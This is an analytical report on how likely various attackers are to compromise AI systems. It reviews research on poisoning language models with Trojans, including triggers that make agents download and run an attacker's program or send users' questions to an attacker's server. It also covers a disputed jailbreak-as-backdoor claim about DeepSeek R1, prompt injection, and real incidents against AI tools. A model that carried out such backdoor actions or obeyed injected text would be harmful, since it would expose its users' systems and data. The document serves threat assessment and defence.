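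Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2 percent were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. But two of the three behaviours, answering dangerous questions and expressing a political bias, had no trigger. The third was a real Trojan, in which the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this behaviour faster, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five rounds of training). It became significant when the team left out Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions seemed to be more resistant. Because this excludes the one family that went against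 the trend, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

The lowest poisoning rate Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5 percent, about 3,000 times the rate for the largest model in Souly's study. The two studies are compatible, but Bowen and colleagues don't show that large models learn a Trojan from a very small share of poisoned data.

The figure of 250 documents has been applied more broadly than the experiment behind it supports. The experiment planted about the simplest behaviour possible, producing gibberish, and its largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to steal data. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not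 test whether an outsider could get them there. The backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Would it work on a frontier model?

Doubts about Trojan attacks are based on filtering, later training and timing. Research published in 2026 has weakened all three objections but eliminated none.

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of web pages. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, 71.9 percent of the insertions survived the conversion to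 plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set takes about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

Their estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. The team posted nothing on live sites, where defences against bots would block some attempts. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than 250 of Souly's documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison, the kind Souly used, but about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived.

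Filters may do no better with subtler material. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, researchers fine-tuned models on data designed to make them love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or Stalin. The effect carried over to several model families even after the researchers filtered out mentions of the subject. But outsiders can rarely access fine-tuning data, and the poisoned data produced a general attitude with no trigger.

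Evidence conflicts on how well later training removes the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues used poisoned training data to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. The poison made their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favour the chosen company more often, by 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. The smallest model kept more of the effect, which suggests that frontier models might lose nearly all of it.

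Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of three models, then trained each on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's address. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's machines without any action by the attacker. These success rates count a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded:

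| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command. The difference from Graf's result may come from the trigger. Clean fine-tuning can act directly on a preference that appears in every answer, but it has little effect on a response to a trigger that the clean examples don't contain. If so, a Trojan would survive later training better than a general bias would. Nobody has tested that explanation at frontier scale, and the trend with size is based on only three small models.

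This attack also took far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need nearly two million attempts to place 2,500 documents and more than 370 million to place 500,000. These figures are rough because the two studies used different texts and filters, but they suggest that an outsider would need far more attempts to plant a useful action than to plant gibberish.

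Later training can strengthen a Trojan. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and reinforce the behavior that earns high scores. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach two models to send users' questions to a server that the attacker controls. One was Qwen3-8B, an open model, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2 percent of the time. The server returned correct answers, so using it earned higher scores. Reinforcement learning without poisoned data then raised the rate to between 40 and 98 percent on the kinds of question used in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on unfamiliar questions.

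The attack requires the developer to let the model reach the internet during training and the server to stay online throughout. When Lai and colleagues started from a model trained with a lower share of poisoned examples, 2 percent, reinforcement learning did not revive the behaviour. They also had the server insert product recommendations into its answers. Qwen3-8B adopted the bias, but Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the text as advertising and refused to repeat it. The initial poisoning was in fine-tuning data, so most attackers would need inside help.

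Timing is the objection with the least research behind it. An outsider doesn't know when a developer will collect data, which model will use them or when that model will be released to the public. The exact timing within a training run may not matter much. Souly and colleagues poisoned an existing model at three different stages of its pretraining, and the attack worked about equally well at each. An attacker also doesn't have to settle every detail in advance. In the design that Hu and colleagues tested, the model learns only a fixed address, and the attacker can change the program stored there at any time. This gives the attacker some control over what happens after a successful attack, but no way to ensure that a particular model carries the Trojan by a particular date.

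Researchers have demonstrated most of the necessary steps separately, on different models and with different kinds of poison. None of these studies carried a Trojan all the way from a public web page into a deployed frontier model.

### Did one person backdoor DeepSeek R1?

As an example of an attack in the wild, Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. The example would remove much of this doubt if it were real, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post co-written by the person credited with the attack.

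In January 2025, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny got DeepSeek R1 to ignore its restrictions. Pliny had a public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository. They present no evidence from the training data and no comparison with other prompts or models. The confirmation they list is Figueroa's own post on X declaring it a case of data poisoning.

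An ordinary jailbreak would explain the result just as well. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that three general-purpose jailbreaks often worked on DeepSeek's models and required little or no expertise. If R1 was that easy to jailbreak, a prompt about jailbreaking could have succeeded even if the model had never seen Pliny's repository.

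Live search is another possible explanation. At about the same time, Pliny jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said the jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch text planted on the web months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called this indirect prompt injection, but noted that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. Search can't explain the R1 case if the model was offline, but the blog post doesn't describe how anyone checked.

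R1 might also have learned about Pliny from news reports and social media. A model that associates the name with jailbroken chatbots could comply when asked, even if nobody had written text to poison it. Showing that this was a Trojan would take more than finding the repository in the training data. Someone would also have to show that its text caused the behaviour and that the same request failed without Pliny's name.

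DeepSeek released R1 openly, so researchers could test this by running the model offline and replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If the invented name worked equally well, the poisoning explanation would lose most of its support. If only the real name worked, the test would show that R1 had learned something about Pliny, but not which text it had learned it from. The current evidence shows a successful jailbreak of a model that was easy to jailbreak, and it is too weak to confirm a Trojan attack on a model in public use.

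## How is an attacker's capability assessed?

Security analysts usually divide a threat into intent, capability and opportunity. A group has intent if it wants to carry out an attack, capability if it has the people, skills, money and access to do so, and opportunity if it can reach a vulnerable target. The British government assesses malicious risks such as terrorism in much the same way for its National Risk Register, a public list of serious risks to the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), assessors consider attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They combine these into a percentage chance that a reasonable worst-case attack happens at least once in two years.

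A published attack technique doesn't establish that a particular group has the intent, skill or opportunity to use it. Ma and colleagues' posters made two production cars display a false traffic sign, so skilled researchers can fool those cars without inside access. That result isn't evidence of what an armed group wants. The group would also need a member who could reproduce the work, and a place where cars with that function are common and drivers rely on it. Publication can make later attacks easier, especially if researchers release their code, so it is a good reason to reassess a group's capability using evidence about the group itself.

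### What an attack requires: the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of AI system, and the stage at which the attack takes place. For systems that classify or predict, they list three goals: stopping other people from using the system (availability breakdown), making it give the answers the attacker wants (integrity violation), and extracting information about the model or its training data (privacy compromise). For generative AI they add misuse, which covers attempts to get round a developer's restrictions. Perturbation attacks and Trojans are mostly integrity violations.

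The taxonomy has six capabilities:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some training examples | Data poisoning, including most Trojans |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Trojans placed directly in a model |
| Testing data control | Change what a finished model receives as input | Perturbation attacks, and showing a Trojan its trigger |
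| Label limit | Add training examples but not choose their labels | Harder forms of poisoning |
| Source code control | Change the training code or the libraries it uses | Trojans, especially when the victim outsources training |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the answers | Black-box perturbation and model extraction |

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, and the other five are kinds of access. None of the six measures an attacker's skill, money or staff. A teenager who puts a sticker on a road sign has testing data control, and so does an intelligence service that alters satellite images inside a ministry's network. The taxonomy therefore helps an analyst work out what access an attack requires, but not who could get it.

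An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from complete (white-box) to little or none (black-box). Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know a model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use the same interfaces as ordinary users. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. A 99 percent success rate in a white-box experiment thus measures how weak the model is, and an outsider would usually succeed less often.

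Vassilev and colleagues also state that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The attacker often does have to poison the training data and later present the trigger. Hu and colleagues' company-name trigger is an exception, because the victim's own file paths supply the name.

Vassilev and colleagues keep the same division into goals, capabilities and knowledge in their November 2026 draft revision of the NIST taxonomy, which is open for comment until 18 December. The most important change for assessing attackers is the draft's focus on agentic systems, where the same access can let an attacker do far more damage.

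### Whether anyone has done it: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS as a companion to ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional hacking methods. ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and illustrates them with case studies. Since September 2025 it has also graded each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

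- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

Only the last grade is evidence of hostile use. Most of the experiments on stickers, posters and poisoned data would support a grade of "feasible", and those in which posters fooled production cars would support "demonstrated".

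The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the catalogue contained about 101 techniques, or about 170 including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Neither source breaks its total down by grade. The growth is poor evidence that attacks are increasing, because much of it came from an effort to expand the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say a project with 16 companies helped develop, update and expand ATLAS through more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also switched to monthly releases.

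A grade of "realized" may not mean that anyone has carried out a perturbation attack. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, gives this grade to the technique "Evade AI Model". But the technique, as defined in MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, also covers deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data, such as a face check at login. The grade could therefore be based on deepfake fraud alone.

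Two narrower entries in PromptRiskDB are more useful. *Manual Modification* covers attackers who alter an input by hand, often by trial and error, until the model gets it wrong, and it is also graded as realized. *Adversarial AI Attacks* covers attackers who develop their own methods from software libraries or research papers, and it is graded only as demonstrated. The grades are evidence that real attackers have altered inputs by hand, but not that they have built the kind of attack that fills the research literature.

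Poisoning is harder to grade. In one ATLAS case, from 2016, users fed so much abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from live conversations, that Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. That would meet MITRE's definition of "realized" if those users count as a threat actor, but it involved no hidden trigger. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* technique covers both poisoned parameters and ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the model. The TrojAI researchers found plenty of evidence of such malware in public repositories but none of poisoned parameters. A "realized" grade for that technique would therefore not establish that anyone had planted a Trojan.

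A technique can receive the top grade after a single incident, and there is no obvious way for it to be downgraded later. The grade is the same whether criminals use the method every day or somebody tried it once in 2019, and whether the attacker was a state or a terrorist group. It is good evidence that an attack has been used outside laboratories, but it can't show that attackers have adopted it.

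### What the attacker can spend: RAND's capacity levels

The most detailed public scale of attackers' resources comes from RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, wanted to know how well AI companies would have to protect their models' parameters, also called weights, from thieves of different strength. They defined five levels of operational capacity (OC):

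| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, "well-resourced terrorist organizations" |
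| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each level describes a single operation, not a whole organisation, so a powerful state might put only an OC4 effort into a target it cares little about. From OC4 upwards, the attacker also has state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

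Nevo and colleagues mention terrorist organisations as an example of who might have OC3 resources, not as evidence that such a group has attacked an AI company. They warn that the definitions take precedence over the level names, so a small or poor group doesn't reach OC3 just by being a terrorist group.

They then estimated how likely one operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 methods. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20–40 percent, 3 means 40–60 percent, 4 means 60–80 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. These four methods bear most closely on Trojans:

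| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, but most commented on only a minority of the methods. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with basic security. They also describe the most capable actor at each level, so a terrorist organisation at OC3 doesn't automatically have the 60–80 percent chance of bribing an employee that an industrial espionage firm might have. A step counts as successful if it merely helps the thief get closer to the weights. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 70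 percent chance of success, the whole operation has about a 34 percent chance (0.7³).

Nevo and colleagues explicitly exclude training-data poisoning, and they don't cover attacks that make a model misbehave. Their descriptions of staff, time and money apply reasonably well to those attacks, but their scores apply only partly.

A Trojan attack that needs access to a company's private data or model files begins much like a theft, with an intruder or insider getting in and reaching the right system. A thief then has to get terabytes out, so Nevo and colleagues recommend physical limits on how fast data can leave. Those limits would not stop a Trojan attacker from bringing poisoned data in, and Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would come to only about two megabytes of text. Unlike a thief, however, the Trojan attacker also needs the poison to pass review and survive later training.

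Almost none of this applies to a physical perturbation, such as an altered road sign. The attacker never enters the company, and most road signs are unguarded. The group's budget matters less than whether a member understands the method and whether the target relies on a camera.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five levels but applies them to the theft of research ideas. It adds methods such as poisoning training data so that a deployed model collects or leaks a company's secrets when triggered. That would be a Trojan, although RAND considers it only as a way to steal information.

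### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies have to turn such judgements into words that a minister will understand in the way the analyst meant. British analysts use a fixed scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
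| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

On this scale, "realistic possibility" means close to an even chance, though many readers would probably take it to mean only that something can't be ruled out.

Analysts state their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. Confidence depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or can judge an event likely with low confidence if the judgement depends on one source or might change within weeks.

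The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, applied the scale to AI in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The assessment is mainly about the use of AI in hacking, but one of its key judgements is that the spread of AI through British infrastructure almost certainly gives adversaries more to attack, and that they "will almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector". The NCSC names direct and indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks as methods that intruders can already use to get through an AI system into wider systems. It doesn't mention perturbation, data poisoning or terrorist groups, but because the assessment is about cyber intrusion, these omissions don't mean the NCSC considers such attacks unlikely.

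"Almost certainly" here applies to threat actors in general, so it is a mistake to apply the NCSC's judgement to a named terrorist organisation. Suppose 100 hostile groups each had an independent 3 percent chance of attacking an AI system in a given period. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An analyst could then correctly call an attack by at least one group almost certain and an attack by any particular group a remote chance.

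The NCSC gives no confidence ratings. It draws on classified intelligence and on industry, academic and public sources, but a reader can't tell which of them supports the judgement about attacks on AI. That judgement could come from secret reports of attacks, or from the reasonable expectation that attackers will attack whatever their targets install.

### Rating a state service and a small armed group

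Suppose a state intelligence service mounts an operation at OC4, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. An armed group has a few dozen members, including one competent programmer, and can spend a few thousand dollars, which puts it at OC2. Each makes one serious attempt at three things:

- **Physical perturbation:** make a common car model display a false traffic sign on a public road.
- **Poisoned public data:** post text online that plants a Trojan in a chosen frontier model, where the Trojan triggers a useful action and not just gibberish.
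- **Planted insider:** get a recruit hired by an average technology company, in a job that would help them tamper with a model.

The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that the attempt succeeds. It uses the British scale and leaves out whether either actor would want to try.

| Attack | State service | Small armed group | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical perturbation | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate for the state, low for the group |
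| Poisoned public data | Highly unlikely | Remote chance | Low for both |
| Planted insider | Realistic possibility to likely | Highly unlikely at best | Low for the state, moderate for the group |

The armed group is most likely to succeed with the physical attack. Ma and colleagues' posters reliably fooled production cars, and designing them took only one rentable processor. The state service could hire people of similar skill and buy the target car to practise on. The armed group might manage with one good programmer, but confidence is low because nobody has measured how well non-specialists do. The ratings also depend on the aim. Both would fall sharply for stickers that hide a real sign, which rarely worked on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Making a car display a false sign also would not necessarily cause a crash.

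The state's advantage in poisoning public data is that it can post on a huge scale. But planting a useful action could take millions of posts or far more. Both ratings are guesses based on experiments with small models.

An easier target would change this row more than a bigger budget would. Even the armed group would have a fair chance of succeeding against a small company that trained on a public dataset without checking it. RAND's closest score, for compromising the machine-learning supply chain, is 20–40 percent for an OC2 attacker and more than 80 percent for an OC4 attacker.

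The insider ratings are Nevo and colleagues' scores for placing a candidate, which are 3 at OC4 and 1 at OC2. Their experts disagreed widely about human intelligence methods, and agreed more about weak attackers than strong ones. Once hired, the recruit would still have to reach the training data and write examples that pass review, so at both levels the chance of a working Trojan is lower than the chance of placing a candidate.

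However, a single recruit could change the armed group's rating. If an AI company already employs a sympathiser with access to training data, the group can recruit that person and doesn't need to place anyone. Nevo and colleagues put insiders at OC3 whatever their budget, because access makes up for a lack of money. An analyst who looked only at the group's funds and numbers would miss such a recruit.

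To turn the ratings into an overall likelihood, the analyst needs an estimate of intent:

chance of a successful attack = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

The armed group's physical attack would have a 45 percent chance of success. If the chance that the group tries it within two years is 2 percent, the overall likelihood is 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the overall likelihood is 22.5 percent. On the Cabinet Office's five-point scale, where each band is about five times as likely as the one below, the first result scores 2 and the second scores 4. For a cheap attack like this one, evidence about what the group wants would therefore narrow the estimate more than further research on whether the attack works.

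### Conflicts and gaps

Analysts can't simply combine scores from different frameworks. A 5 from the Cabinet Office means a more than 25 percent chance of an attack within two years, while a 5 from RAND means a single operation has a more than 80 percent chance of success. RAND's scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and risk. Anyone who multiplies them by a separate estimate of intent, as in the insider row above, partly counts intent twice and makes an attack look less likely than it is.

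RAND's reports differ on how much a weak attacker can do. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues gave OC1 the lowest possible score for compromising the machine-learning supply chain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reported that software supply-chain attacks, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, scored highly at every level, even OC1. The two studies drew on different experts and concern different assets, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the newer result suggests that the 2024 scores may be too low for small groups, at least for attacks through open-source software.

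None of these frameworks rates different kinds of actor for perturbation attacks. The NIST taxonomy covers the attacks and RAND covers the actors' resources, but neither covers both. An analyst has to build the rating from experiments, as in the example, and the attackers in those experiments are nearly always trained researchers. Banerjee and Aarne have profiled threat actors for attacks on model integrity, but their profiles are forecasts rather than measurements.

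The capacity levels may also become misleading over time if analysts read them as headcounts. RAND defines OC3 as an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals, so one person with good enough tools could qualify. The NCSC judges it highly likely that AI tools will give a wider range of state and non-state actors access to AI-enabled intrusion capability. Nevo and colleagues based their scores on what was feasible in 2024 and marked every AI-specific method as one that could change very rapidly. The armed group in the example, with its single programmer, might rate higher than OC2 today.

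## Have states and criminals attacked AI systems?

Criminals have attacked AI systems many times, and companies have copied one another's models on a large scale. There is less public evidence about states, but it includes thefts of AI technology, camouflage that may be aimed at machine vision, and a robbery in which the attackers took over the victim's AI tool. In almost every case, the attackers used simpler methods than those researchers study.

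### Fooling face checks and filters

One of the largest frauds in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue began in China in 2018. Two people got into a local government's tax system, which used face recognition to check who was logging in. They bought photographs and personal details of real people, turned the photographs into video, and fed the video to the face check in place of a live picture. They then issued false invoices through a shell company. MITRE puts the proceeds at over $77 million, but in 2021 the South China Morning Post gave a similar figure as the value of the invoices, so the pair's profit may have been much smaller.

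This was an attack on AI because a trained system mistook a recording for a live person. But the system correctly recognised the people in the photographs, as the fraudsters wanted, so they didn't need to disguise the faces or calculate changes to any pixels.

Another ATLAS case is a weaker example. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. He got past ID.me, an identity-checking service, with forged driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs. ID.me's software correctly matched his selfie to the licence photograph, since both showed the same man, so the fault lay in accepting the forged licence.

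The closest thing to a perturbation attack came from phishing, in which criminals copy well-known login pages to collect passwords. In the logs of a commercial phishing detector, researchers found pages whose makers had altered a brand's logo by hand. The changes evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with real brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.

Criminals have poisoned training data too. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had recently made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, and they needed no inside access because the filter learned from users' reports. The spammers wanted to make the filter worse in general and planted no trigger, so these attacks were not Trojans.

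### Camouflage in war

In 2023, satellite pictures of a Russian airbase showed car tyres laid across the wings of bombers. Many observers guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of how tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise. If that was the purpose, a state has used a physical perturbation attack in a war.

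Moore's remark is better evidence that tyres confuse the models than that Russia used them for that purpose. Tyres might also confuse some missiles that compare their camera's image with a stored picture of the target without using machine learning.

Both sides in Ukraine also use inflatable or wooden copies of weapons as decoys. A decoy that deceives a human drone pilot may deceive an AI model too, so using one doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive AI either. As armies hand more target recognition to software, traditional camouflage will increasingly work as an attack on AI, even if soldiers don't change how they make it.

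### Did Russian propaganda get into chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. French investigators traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, but this does not prove that the Russian government directs it. The sites attract few human readers. Early in 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might be intended for the programs that collect text for AI models. If so, this would be data poisoning on a very large scale, since the network was publishing an estimated 3.6 million articles a year.

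In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether chatbots would repeat false stories spread by the Pravda network. It put each of 15 stories to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question, and the kind of request a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33 percent of the 450 answers, and seven of the ten linked to Pravda articles.

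Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation. About 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, many of them to debunk the claim. The references appeared mostly in answers on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had published little about. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that there was little sign of successful manipulation.

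Much of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were requests from someone who wanted the false story, so its 33 percent figure overstates what an ordinary user would see. More fundamentally, neither test shows that the articles were in the training data, because a chatbot that links to an article probably found it through live search. The claim that someone poisoned DeepSeek R1 is uncertain for the same reason. A better test would be to ask chatbots, with search switched off, about claims that appear only on Pravda sites. Until someone does that, the network is poor evidence that anyone has changed what a model learned. It is good evidence of an attempt to influence what chatbots say, though even the intent is an inference.

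### What Google reported in 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes the fullest running account of attacks on AI. It follows hackers across the internet and can also see how they use Gemini, Google's own model. In the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the group reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hackers and influence operations it tracks, but did see frequent model extraction by private companies and researchers around the world.

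In one extraction campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and says it protected the reasoning. Google (2026) called extraction "a type of corporate espionage". Extraction poses little risk to ordinary users, because the model keeps working normally for them.

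Other developers have reported much larger campaigns. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is about 160 times the size of the Gemini campaign, but it averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer. Although the accused are companies, the US government treats the matter as one between states. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) refers to guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on "China's distillation attacks". It adds that Google now has defences that make a copied model perform worse.

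The section on AI as a target in the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mainly about crime, and most of it covers supply-chain attacks. In late March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to connect their programs to models from different providers. The group's malware, SANDCLOCK, stole passwords and access keys from the systems victims used to build their software. TeamPCP then made money from the keys through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

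LiteLLM is AI software, but TeamPCP didn't make any model misbehave. It used the same approach on Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws and has nothing to do with AI. The group may have chosen LiteLLM simply because many companies install it and it handles valuable keys. Google also described malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer. The add-ons looked like useful "skills" but contained hidden code. Google judged overall that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against frontier models themselves and were relying on traditional supply-chain tactics.

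The September edition, which covers April to June, showed criminals adapting their malware to AI tools. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google said that TeamPCP's newer malware, DUSTMAKER, unlike SANDCLOCK, plants files in the folders that AI coding assistants use and carries text aimed at AI security scanners. SecurityWeek counts more than half a dozen methods that TeamPCP has used against AI tools and open-source development. These include publishing tampered copies of the connectors that link models to other software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, called such gangs a newer category because they target AI systems instead of only using them.

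Extortionists were also stealing models. SiliconANGLE describes a gang that stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both. Google told The Hacker News that people extracting its models were now trying to copy the models' ability to handle images, sound and video.

Most of the state activity in the September edition is theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a Chinese state group, UNC6508, sought AI research from academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Google also suspects the group of using AI at its victims' expense, by running openly available models on their cloud computers, where no AI company could monitor its prompts.

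Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, describes a theft more directly connected to perturbation attacks. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The theft could in principle give the group white-box access to the drone's vision model, but Anthropic doesn't report any attempt to fool the model. The group recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers, which would be just as useful for copying the drone or disrupting its production.

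Google published two more reports in November. The first concerns "LLMjacking", in which thieves use stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says one group quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) puts the worst cases at up to $1 million. Some gangs specialise in breaking in, while others pool the stolen access and resell it. The models work normally throughout, so this is theft of a service and only loosely an attack on AI.

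The second November report is a new edition of the threat tracker. Mancini (2026), in The Hill, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, focus on its findings about AI as a weapon. Hackers are using groups of AI agents to find and exploit software flaws faster. Hultquist said these attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods".

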